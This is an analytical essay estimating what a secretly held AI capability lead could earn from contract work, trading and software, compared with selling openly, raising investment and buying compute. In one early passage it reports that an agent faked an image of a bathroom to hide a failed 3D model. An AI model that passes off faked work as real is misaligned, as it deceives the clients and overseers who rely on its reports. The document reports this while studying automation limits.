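Public AI systems still fail at most paid freelance projects. The best evidence is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI agents, systems that work through a task over many steps by themselves, on 240 projects already completed by professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product design, architecture, data analysis, video and games. Each agent received the original instructions and files. Human judges compared its result with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would have accepted it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which an agent's work passed.

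In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of the test's 240 projects. By the following summer Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The latest ranking from Scale Labs, which helped to create the test, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project. Some of the rise may come from more generous test conditions. The first agents had a budget of $30 for each project, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, and a second agent that criticised its work before submission.

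Early agents mostly failed for simple reasons. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists poor quality in 45.6% of failures and incomplete work in 35.7%, and some projects failed in more than one way. Other failures included files that would not open and drawings of a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

A holder selling finished work would have to catch such faults before the client did, and agents are bad at this too. The Center for AI Safety calibrated an automated judge to match human verdicts on older models, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%. One reason is that the judge has to open each project in professional software and inspect it as a client would, which the agents doing the work also find hard. GPT-5.5 once used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it had failed to model properly, and only someone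 who opened the 3D file would have noticed. A secret system might check its own work far better. If it couldn't, the holder would have to pay people to inspect the work, and the number of inspectors would limit sales.

Agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken a professional longer, so length alone doesn't put a contract out of reach. But the test leaves out work that requires talking with the client, and Scale Labs gives customer service and tutoring as examples. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the test's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not show that an AI could do a whole job. Large IT contracts depend heavily on meetings and changing instructions, so the holder of a secret lead would probably find them harder than the test results suggest.

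The valuable projects for the holder are those that its system can finish and public ones cannot. If Opus 5.5 can do a job, any client can have it done for the price of the computing, and competitors will push the price towards that level. If the secret system passed 80% of projects, it would face only human competitors on about 59% of them and could charge nearly what people charge. The professionals in the test charged an average of $632.60 for 28.9 hours' work, or about $22 an hour.

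### From bid to payment

Freelance platforms pay quickly. Upwork, for example, bills clients weekly for hourly contracts and releases the money about ten days after each week ends. A holder that found clients in its first two weeks could have some cash within a month.

Large clients take much longer because they usually invite several suppliers to bid, then check the winner and negotiate terms. European Union rules normally give bidders at least 30 days to submit an electronic bid for a large public contract under the open procedure. After choosing a winner, the authority has to wait at least ten days before signing, and it then generally has 30 days to pay an invoice. These periods add up to 70 days, not counting the time to compare bids or do the work, so a seven-week lead would usually end before the first payment.

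Private companies can move faster but often take longer to pay. Accenture waits about a month and a half on average to be paid, even though its clients know it well.

The table assumes that the holder wins a tenth of Upwork's volume and 1% of the four large firms' revenue. It also assumes that freelance income starts after one month and corporate contract income after three and a half months, two to win the work and one and a half to be paid.

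| Source of work | Monthly sales | Seven weeks | Four months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance platform | $33 million | $20 million | $100 million | $0.37 billion |
| Corporate contracts | $116 million | $0 | $58 million | $0.98 billion |
| Total | $149 million | $20 million | $0.16 billion | $1.35 billion |

Like the other examples that assume a constant earning rate, this one is generous, because the holder would not reach these shares in its first month.

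An established AI developer could earn more by selling finished work to companies that already buy its models. Rijo reports that more than 1,900 customers each pay Anthropic over $1 million a year. If the developer had that many and each bought an extra $100,000 of contract work a month, sales would be $190 million a month. Existing agreements might shorten the total delay before payment to two months, and the developer would then receive about $0.4 billion in four months and $1.9 billion in twelve. But these customers know the developer well and would probably notice that its contract team did better work than the models it sold them.

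### Thirty thousand agents

The holder's computers would limit how much work it could sell. Anthropic reported in 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform. Running around the clock, that many agents would work 720,000 hours a day. If the company sold every hour at $50, it would take in $36 million a day, or about $1.8 billion in seven weeks, $4.4 billion in four months and $13.1 billion in a year, before the cost of running the agents. These totals depend heavily on the price and the number of hours sold.

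| Hours sold and price | Seven weeks | Four months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hours at $50 | $1.8 billion | $4.4 billion | $13.1 billion |
| All hours at $22 | $0.8 billion | $1.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| A quarter of the hours at $50 | $0.4 billion | $1.1 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 21% of the hours at $22 | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 5% of the hours at $50 | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.7 billion |

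The fourth row combines the average price in the Remote Labor Index with the best public automation rate, assuming clients pay only for work they accept.

An agent may do more work in an hour than a professional. The Center for AI Safety notes that current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. An agent that did ten hours of human work in an hour, at $22 for each of those ten hours, would earn $220. At that rate the holder could reach the top row by selling less than a quarter of its agents' hours. The example could therefore be too low if the secret system is fast as well as good, provided that clients pay for the result and don't ask for a discount because the work was done quickly.

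But clients have only so much work to give out. The $13.1 billion in the top row is more than three times what all of Upwork's clients spent there in 2024 and more than two and a half times what Accenture added to its revenue in a year. Selling only a quarter of the hours at $50 would still bring in over 80% of what Upwork's clients spent. To win that much work, the holder would have to cut prices sharply or take large contracts away from firms like Accenture, which have spent decades building relationships with their clients.

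If the holder instead sells $190 million of work a month, the figure for an established developer selling to its existing customers, its agents would need about 3.8 million hours, billed at $50 an hour. They work roughly 22 million hours a month, so more than 80% of their time would be unused. Demand limits earnings in this case, and adding agents would bring in almost nothing. A holder with only a tenth as many agents might not have enough, which matters for a small group that controls only part of a company's chips.

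As with trading, a holder with far more agents than clients can keep busy could use the spare chips for research and lose almost no income. This again supports the view that research is the better use of a lead, but only for a holder with that many agents.

The estimates for software sales and contract work weaken the case for keeping a lead secret to profit from it. In four months, a hidden seller would take in perhaps $0.2 billion to $0.4 billion from contract work and tens of millions of dollars from software, before compute costs. Trading could bring in $1 billion to $4 billion over the same period if the system had the forecasting skill, so Mollick was probably right that a secret system would make money fastest in the markets. The estimates give more support to Ball's argument for selling openly, because the record growth in 2026 came from customers who knew what they were buying and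 had bought it before. Anyone keeping a lead secret would have to give up most of that advantage. The case for secret sales would be stronger with a lead of a year or more, which would give slow customers time to buy and pay.

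## What the earnings add up to, and what selling openly brings in

The thousand-stock trading example and thirty thousand agents selling every hour of their work for $50 would together earn about $3.4 billion in seven weeks, $8.3 billion in four months and $24.8 billion in a year, before costs.

Both examples are near the most their routes could earn, so a fair estimate has to set less flattering assumptions beside them.

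### A low, a middle and a high case

All amounts are in billions of dollars, before the cost of compute. The second decimal is there only so that the columns add up.

| Route and case | Assumptions | Seven weeks | Four months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading, low | 0.25% edge in 1,000 stocks a day, price impact on buying and selling | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Trading, middle | 0.5% edge, price impact on buying and selling | 0.91 | 2.19 | 6.56 |
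| Trading, high | 0.5% edge, price impact on buying only | 1.62 | 3.89 | 11.67 |
| Contract work, low | A tenth of Upwork's volume, paid after one month | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Contract work, middle | The same, plus $190 million a month from a developer's existing customers, paid after two months | 0.02 | 0.48 | 2.27 |
| Contract work, high | 30,000 agents, every hour sold at $50 and paid at once | 1.76 | 4.38 | 13.14 |
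| Software, low | Lovable's early growth, after three months of delays | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Software, middle | Cursor's growth in 2025, same delays | 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Software, high | Anthropic's growth in 2025, same delays | 0 | 0.03 | 2.26 |
| Total, low | | 0.13 | 0.37 | 1.23 |
| Total, middle | | 0.93 | 2.67 | 9.13 |
| Total, high | | 3.38 | 8.30 | 27.07 |

Software adds nothing to the short window and at most $30 million to the middle one, because delays use up three of the four months. Even in the high case, software is only 8% of the one-year total.

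Trading provides most of the four-month earnings in the low and middle cases, so those totals depend on a skill no public model has shown. They also assume the holder has its accounts and capital ready. The middle case requires buying or shorting about $16 billion of shares every day. If setting up the trading desk took two months, the four-month total would fall from $2.7 billion to $1.6 billion.

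In the middle case for contract work, a known developer sells finished jobs to companies that already buy its models, and it can lose some of those customers as a result. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, citing Forbes. The table leaves out these losses.

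### What the same chips could earn elsewhere

According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $107 million a day. The share that hidden work would use depends on how many chips an agent needs. No developer publishes that number, but we can make a rough guess from prices.

Sacra reports that Anthropic charges $50 for every million tokens (pieces of text) that Claude Fable 5.1 writes. An agent writing 55 tokens a second produces about 200,000 in an hour, which would cost a customer $10. If the text the agent reads costs another $10, an hour of its work sells for $20.

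The cost to the developer is much lower. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* cites people familiar with a presentation in which Anthropic told prospective investors that its gross margin was 85%. If the other 15% is all compute, an agent-hour uses $3 of compute. Running 30,000 agents around the clock would then cost $2.2 million a day, about 2% of Anthropic's compute bill.

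Using chips for hidden work takes them away from other uses. Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that its customers want more compute than it can supply, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). If so, moving an agent from customers to hidden work loses the developer the full $20 an hour in sales, so the hidden work should be charged at $20 an hour instead of $3.

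The shortage may last. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold, though its researchers warn that the two are hard to compare directly.

The table below gives the totals after each charge, in billions of dollars, for 30,000 agents running throughout. Agents without a contract look for trades or write software.

| Case | Charge per agent-hour | Seven weeks | Four months | Twelve months |
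|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $3, cost of chips | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Middle | $3, cost of chips | 0.8 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| High | $3, cost of chips | 3.3 | 8.0 | 26.3 |
| Low | $20, lost sales | −0.6 | −1.4 | −4.0 |
| Middle | $20, lost sales | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| High | $20, lost sales | 2.7 | 6.5 | 21.8 |

The rows with a $3 charge show the net yield. The rows with a $20 charge show the gain over selling the same hours to customers, and in the low case the developer would earn more by serving customers. But a sensible developer wouldn't keep idle agents running. In the middle case, clients need only about a fifth of the agents' hours. Selling the rest to customers would cut the lost sales over four months from $1.8 billion to about $0.35 billion, though it would leave fewer agents to look for trades.

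The $20 could be far too high or far too low. Sacra describes a biology project in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. That is roughly 10,500 tokens per agent-hour, which would cost at most 53 cents. But a secret system would probably need more chips per token than any public model, since the strongest models are usually the most expensive to run. Fable 5.1 already costs two and a half times as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5. If the secret system cost two and a half times as much as Fable 5.1, customers would pay $50 for the tokens in an hour of its work, the same as the contract client pays. The holder would then gain nothing by doing the work itself.

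The chips could come from research instead. Epoch AI, using reports in The Information, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on serving customers, so research had the larger share. Taking 2% of all compute for four months would use as much as all the developer's chips provide in about two and a half days. That seems little to give up for a few billion dollars, unless the system speeds up research so much that every chip-hour of research lengthens the lead.

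A developer may not be able to reassign every chip it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes estimates of the compute used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. The totals cover research, training and serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, they include machines that cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run to sell the developers' models, and the developer may be unable to switch these machines to research. If so, it could not use them for hidden work either.

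Renting extra chips at short notice is possible but expensive. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). When demand exceeded supply in the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a significantly higher price, and this was the main reason for its operating loss.

### Revenue from selling openly

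Anthropic's revenue was about $9 billion in an average seven weeks of the third quarter, about $21 billion in the four months to the end of September and $35 billion in the year to that date. Each sum exceeds the high case for the same length of time. OpenAI expected revenue of $35 billion for all of 2026, or nearly $12 billion per four months, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's because OpenAI leaves out the cloud platforms' share of a sale (You and Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, 2026).

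An established developer, however, could keep selling its older models while it kept a new one secret, so it would lose only the extra sales from the new model, not its total revenue. The first row of the next table bases those extra sales on Anthropic's pace in 2026, when its run rate rose by about $7.2 billion a month.

| Billions of dollars | Seven weeks | Four months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
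| Extra open sales | 0.8 | 4.8 | 43 |
| The same after serving costs, 85% margin | 0.7 | 4.1 | 37 |
| The same after serving costs, 40% margin | 0.3 | 1.9 | 17 |
| Hidden work, middle case, after chips | 0.8 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| Hidden work, high case, after chips | 3.3 | 8.0 | 26.3 |

The 40% is Anthropic's gross margin for 2025 as given by Epoch AI, again from The Information. If the 85% figure is right, selling access has become far more profitable in a year. Business Standard's sources also gave a "compute margin" of more than 40%, which is the share of revenue left after paying for all compute, including research. The public accounts give a similar figure, since revenue of $17.0 billion less $9.9 billion of compute leaves 42%. The gross margin is the better measure here because the developer would pay for its research whether or not it released the model.

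On these numbers, selling openly earns clearly more than keeping the lead secret over a year, and more by a smaller margin over four months. Over seven weeks, secrecy earns slightly more in the middle case, provided the trading desk is ready on the first day.

The figures for open sales probably overstate the cost of secrecy. You and Bye separate growth that comes from better models from growth that comes from more people adopting existing ones, and they expect revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving. If half of Anthropic's growth would have happened with its older models, keeping the new one secret costs about $2 billion over four months, a little less than the $2.4 billion the hidden work brings in. Over a year it costs about $18 billion, still more than twice the middle case. Falling prices also reduce what open sellers earn. According to Sacra, Anthropic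 estimated that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

Open sales do have an advantage in speed. Sacra reports that 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. These customers can switch to a better model the day it comes out, without signing a new contract. Because the margin is high, the extra money from a better model also doesn't depend on finding clients for thousands of separate jobs.

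Neither company can freely spend its revenue. OpenAI made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its most recent quarter, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in nine months, after paying for research and staff. The middle case would earn about $6.1 billion after chip costs over the same nine months, nearly doubling that cash flow. This comparison is the best evidence for Mollick's and Abramovitch's view, since even a company with record sales would notice the extra money.

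### What investors pay for growth they can see

Sales are the smaller part of what openness brings in. The largest developers raised far more from investors in 2026 than they earned.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 February | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| OpenAI | March | $122 billion | about $850 billion |
| Anthropic | 28 May | $65 billion | $965 billion |
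| Anthropic | 18 November | $107.3 billion | about $1.5 trillion |
| OpenAI | still open on 1 December | up to $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |

Sacra gives the terms of Anthropic's two private rounds, and finanzen.at's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026) gives those of OpenAI's March round. The November sum combines $81.3 billion from Anthropic's public share sale with $26 billion of shares sold privately at the same price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the private buyers, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic's seven founders received about $1.9 billion of the total by selling more than 23 million of their own shares at $83 each.

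The company itself therefore received about $105 billion in November and about $200 billion over the year. The November money alone is nearly four times the high estimate of earnings from twelve months of hidden work. Anthropic gave up part of its ownership for this money, so it isn't income, but it can pay for chips just as well.

Some of that money depends on growth that investors can see. At the offer price, investors valued Anthropic at about 18.5 times its run rate of $81 billion. If a new model on open sale added half of the recent growth, or $3.6 billion of run rate a month, the extra run rate after four months would be $14.4 billion, worth about $270 billion at the same multiple. If the company then sold 7% of itself, as Anthropic did in November, the growth would bring in about $19 billion from investors, on top of the roughly $2 billion from sales.

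Investors don't apply a fixed multiple, though. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October 2026, but investors cut their estimate of its value that same month. After the Nasdaq 100 share index fell 6.4% on 5 November, the valuation under discussion fell further, to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A developer that had to sell shares in a bad month might therefore raise much less than $19 billion.

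Lenders also lend against prospects they can examine. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the data centres Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion. Much of this debt was arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped. A company could not borrow like that against a lead it kept secret.

### Which assumption matters most

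The next table starts from the middle case for four months, $2.4 billion after chips, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Middle case | Less favourable | Result | More favourable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.5% | 0.25% | $0.5 billion | 1% | $17.7 billion |
| Window | Four months | Seven weeks | $0.8 billion | Twelve months | $8.3 billion |
| Share of agent hours sold | About a fifth | None | $1.9 billion | All, paid at once | $6.3 billion |
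| Chips per agent-hour | $3 | $30 | $0 | $1 | $2.6 billion |
| Number of agents | 30,000 | 60,000 | $2.1 billion | 15,000 | $2.5 billion |

The edge matters most because trading profit rises with its cube. The $17.7 billion figure is barely credible, since the holder would have to place more than $60 billion of orders a day. But people who agree about markets can still disagree widely about a secret lead, because someone who expects an edge of 1% will think the money enormous, while someone who expects 0.25% will think it hardly worth the trouble.

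In the middle case, adding agents lowers the total because there are too few clients, so each extra agent adds only cost. If the holder could sell every hour, 60,000 agents would raise the total to about $10.4 billion. The effect of adding agents therefore depends on the share of hours sold, and a forecast that only multiplies agents by a price per hour leaves out the difficulty of finding enough clients.

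If all of Anthropic's recent growth counts as the cost of secrecy, the middle case needs an edge of about 0.6% to match open sales over four months and nearly 0.9% over twelve. By the same rough conversion as before, that means predicting the direction correctly about 62% and 67% of the time, respectively, in a thousand stocks, every day. Other traders must also not adapt. If the edge shrank by a tenth each month, the middle case would earn $1.7 billion in four months instead of $2.4 billion.

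If the system has no edge in forecasting markets, hidden work brings in only about $0.2 billion in four months, far less than open sales on any of these assumptions. To do better in secret, the holder would also have to match what investors pay for visible growth, which may be ten times the sales. A company that can raise money publicly would bring in more by staying secret only if the system is very good at forecasting markets and investors are unwilling to buy the company's shares.

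### Money that needs nobody's permission

In late 2026, investors became less willing to put in money. In September, OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported a first instalment on 6 November, but the Financial Times found that the round was still unfinished at the start of December. One adviser to wealthy investors said that none of their clients wanted to take part.

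Part of the problem was trust in OpenAI's figures. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that the company told investors in September that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month before.

Supporters of secret use can fairly argue that a trader doesn't have to persuade anyone that its forecasts are good, and that it profits whether or not investors are nervous about AI. Trading also brings in money without adding shareholders who want a say in the company. In a year when nobody would buy shares in AI companies, the middle case's $8.3 billion might look very good.

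That sum would still not keep a large developer going. According to Sacra, Anthropic has $69.8 billion of payments due under its purchase and lease agreements in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, more than eight times as much. OpenAI had over $100 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of the third quarter and was still looking for more, according to finanzen.at. A company with costs of this size needs customers and investors even if its secret trading goes well.

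The sums are different for a small group that has the right to use the system and keep what it earns. It has no data centres to pay for, and its starting capital limits its profit, because its orders are too small for price impact to matter much. Suppose it starts with $100 million, borrows nothing, finds the 0.5% edge in the same thousand stocks and reinvests its profit every day. It would have about $118 million after seven weeks, $148 million after four months and $320 million after a year.

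If the group had ten members, each would gain nearly $5 million over four months. That could change their lives, but it would be negligible in a developer's accounts. Borrowing would raise both the gain and the risk of losing everything. To reach the billions in the middle case, the group would need the company's capital, and then the company would have a claim on the profit.

Founders have less reason to trade secretly. Anthropic's seven founders still own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price according to The Paypers, and each received about $270 million for shares sold in November. Relative to what they already have, secret trading would earn the most for insiders with authority over the system and few shares in the company.

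## What computing capacity costs and how soon it can be had

What extra compute can add to a lead depends on its price and on how soon the chips start work.

The industry measures large amounts of compute by the electricity used. A gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant, according to Quartz (2026). It can power about 480,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, at the ratio in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The GB300 is a recent graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work.

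### Renting a cluster for a few months

Cloud companies rent out GPUs by the hour. In mid-October 2026 customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, 100,000 H100s would cost $0.8 billion to rent for four months and would draw roughly 140 megawatts.

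Newer chips cost more. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $5.45 an hour for the latest generation in November 2026, up from $2.12 two years earlier. At that price, renting a gigawatt of GB300s for four months would cost about $7.6 billion. That estimate is rough because Sarı's latest-generation group includes a gaming card but no GB300s, and large customers often pay less than advertised.

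Finding the chips may be harder than paying for them. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. When it looked for just 64 older GPUs, half the providers it asked had nothing left. SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find GPUs to rent, so it has a commercial interest in the shortage, but later prices support its account. Rents for Nvidia's H200 rose 160% from January, and those for the newer B200 rose 120%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

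Providers also rarely rent out large clusters for the four months a holder might want. Most rentals run for at least six months, and the large providers prefer a year or more. AI developers usually rent clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts for four or five years.

### Building one gigawatt

Young Liu, chairman of the server maker Foxconn, says a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips would cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. It would hold up to 3,557 racks, or cabinets of servers, at about $9.1 million each. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the figure at up to $50 billion, according to The Information.

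Both men sell the equipment, but Anthropic's borrowing arrangements suggest a similar total. According to Epoch AI, investors committed $34.5 billion to buy just over a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease. Other lenders put $15.2 billion into buildings with room for 1.43 gigawatts.

| Cost per gigawatt | Chips, servers and networking | Buildings, cooling and power equipment | Total |
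|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin | $32.4 billion | $14.6 billion | $47 billion |
| Anthropic's loans, TPUs | up to $34.5 billion | $10.6 billion | about $45 billion |

The buildings cost slightly more than the loans, because the developers also put in their own money. A round figure of $45 billion is reasonable for the calculations below.

Mechanical and electrical systems make up nearly a third of a data center's total cost, according to estimates by the brokerage Bernstein summarised in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, batteries and other backup supplies 4%, and cooling about 4%. On a $45 billion site, the transformers would cost more than $2 billion.

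Electricity is a small part of the annual cost. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site owned by a large US cloud company and using a slightly older Nvidia system costs $8.5 billion a year, with the cost of the chips and buildings spread over their working lives. On the model's assumptions, electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of that. Liu's estimate for electricity is $1.3 billion, which would be about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour if the site drew a full gigawatt all year. The annual cost depends much more on how long the chips last, rising to about $13 billion if they last three years and falling to $7 billion if they last seven.

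Four months of ownership therefore cost about $2.8 billion per gigawatt, compared with $7.6 billion for renting. Even someone who needs the chips only briefly might prefer to buy and resell them, because old chips have kept their value unusually well. Nvidia's six-year-old A100, for example, cost more to rent in the autumn of 2026 than in January. But a buyer also needs a building with power for the chips.

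### Matching a leading company's yearly spending

The third scale is the *capital expenditure* of the largest technology companies, meaning what they spend on assets that last for years. Most of the recent growth in this spending is for AI. Fitzgerald (2026, *Follow the CAPEX*) collected the companies' spending plans for 2026 as they stood in January and October.

| Company | January plan | October plan |
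|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, or about $560 million a day. In the middle case, a four-month secret lead would make $2.4 billion after chip costs, enough to cover a little over four days of Alphabet's spending. A twelve-month lead would make $8.3 billion, enough to cover 15 days. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027.

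OpenAI spends less but is growing faster. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The company expects its capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, the additional sites would cost about $455 billion to build. OpenAI rents most of its compute, so cloud companies and their lenders would pay most of that upfront and recover it through years of rent.

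### What the earnings would buy

The holder's share of new capacity depends on how much the world adds in a year. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, triple the total a year earlier, so about 13 million were new. Sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the world should add about 33 million in 2026.

According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 15 million H100-equivalents need just over 10 gigawatts. Newer chips do perhaps 1.4 times as much work for the same power, so 33 million H100-equivalents would need about 16 gigawatts. Dividing the four companies' $730 billion by $45 billion per gigawatt also gives 16. The match is partly luck, since Amazon's total includes warehouses and many other companies buy AI chips, but 16 gigawatts is unlikely to be wrong by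 more than a factor of two.

The table uses the net yields for all three routes together.

| Case and window | Net yield | Capacity it would build | Share of 2026's new capacity | Capacity it would rent for four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, seven weeks | $0.03 billion | 1 MW | below 0.01% | 4 MW |
| Low, four months | $0.1 billion | 2 MW | 0.01% | 13 MW |
| Low, twelve months | $0.4 billion | 9 MW | 0.06% | 50 MW |
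| Middle, seven weeks | $0.8 billion | 18 MW | 0.1% | 105 MW |
| Middle, four months | $2.4 billion | 53 MW | 0.3% | 310 MW |
| Middle, twelve months | $8.3 billion | 184 MW | 1.2% | 1,090 MW |
| High, seven weeks | $3.3 billion | 73 MW | 0.5% | 430 MW |
| High, four months | $8.0 billion | 178 MW | 1.1% | 1,050 MW |
| High, twelve months | $26.3 billion | 584 MW | 3.7% | 3,440 MW |

Even in the most favourable case, the holder of the lead could build less than two-thirds of a gigawatt. Borrowing would help, if lenders agreed without seeing the lead. In the middle case, a holder with $2.4 billion could build 0.27 gigawatts if it borrowed four dollars for each dollar of its own.

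The last column assumes the capacity is available to rent. No one has advertised three gigawatts of spare capacity, and a buyer looking for that much would push up the price for itself and everyone else.

### From payment to working chips

The wait depends on how the holder gets the compute.

| Way of getting compute | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Build from empty land | a year at the fastest, often close to two |
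| Double the chips at a working site | five and a half months at Colossus 1 |
| Fit out a building with a finished roof | about five months |
| Install delivered chips in a hall that is ready | a few weeks to three months |
| Take over a cluster that is already running | about two months at Colossus 1 |

The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The fastest of the five gigawatt-scale sites due in 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which aimed to reach a gigawatt in 12 months. Epoch AI allows 150 days after a roof is complete to fit out the interior and install and connect the racks, and longer if the cooling or power isn't ready. A holder who bought a finished shell at the start of a four-month window would still be installing racks when the window ended.

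Getting power is often the slowest part of adding computing capacity. Utilities can take years to connect a site that needs as much electricity as a city, because they may have to build new lines and substations first. Few developers already have a large connection and the permits, which is why Anthropic spread its 1.43 gigawatts over five sites run by different developers. A company can avoid the wait by generating its own power, but SemiAnalysis lists gas turbines among the products whose prices have risen sharply.

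Chips are scarce too. Each AI processor needs advanced memory, and SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of memory in early 2026 were four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, which led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new clusters. The most advanced processors also depend on a manufacturing process called N3, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, had little spare N3 capacity. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Vera Rubin chips by the end of July, but had started shipping them by the autumn.

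Even the companies with the most money face these delays. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Anthropic has signed compute agreements worth $213.8 billion that can be terminated or that depend on another company's financing, sites or approvals. It expects only $4.3 billion of that to fall due by the end of September 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

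People in the industry disagree about whether money or equipment is the tighter limit. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, called capital "the primary bottleneck". Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's borrowing concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit for leading AI developers. Both could be right, since smaller cloud companies borrow on worse terms than Anthropic's suppliers do. A secret lead would be worth more to a company limited by money, but at $45 billion a gigawatt, a few billion dollars would buy only a small fraction of a gigawatt.

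### Spending the money before the window closes

Money earned in month four of a four-month window cannot become working chips in time by any of these methods. The same goes for money earned earlier if the wait is long enough:

Money spent in time = monthly earnings × (window − wait)

In the middle case, the holder of the lead earns about $0.6 billion a month after chip costs. If a rented cluster takes two months to get working, only the $1.2 billion earned in the first two months can pay for computing capacity that is ready before rivals catch up. A three-month wait cuts that to $0.6 billion. With a two-month wait, none of the earnings from a seven-week lead can be spent in time, while a twelve-month lead leaves $6.9 billion that can.

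The two-month figure comes from the best recent example of a company getting a lot of compute quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to take over all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs, and part of Colossus 2. It paid $1.25 billion a month, and less in May and June while capacity ramped up, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. Epoch AI thought the price might include a large premium.

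Colossus 1 was available because SpaceX had trouble using it. Slow connections and mismatched chips made it hard to link the cluster to the company's other data centres, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. The holder of a secret lead could not count on another opportunity like that, and could also lose any capacity it rented. Anthropic's rent will reach about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but either side can give 90 days' notice to end one agreement from January 2027 and the other from March, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*.

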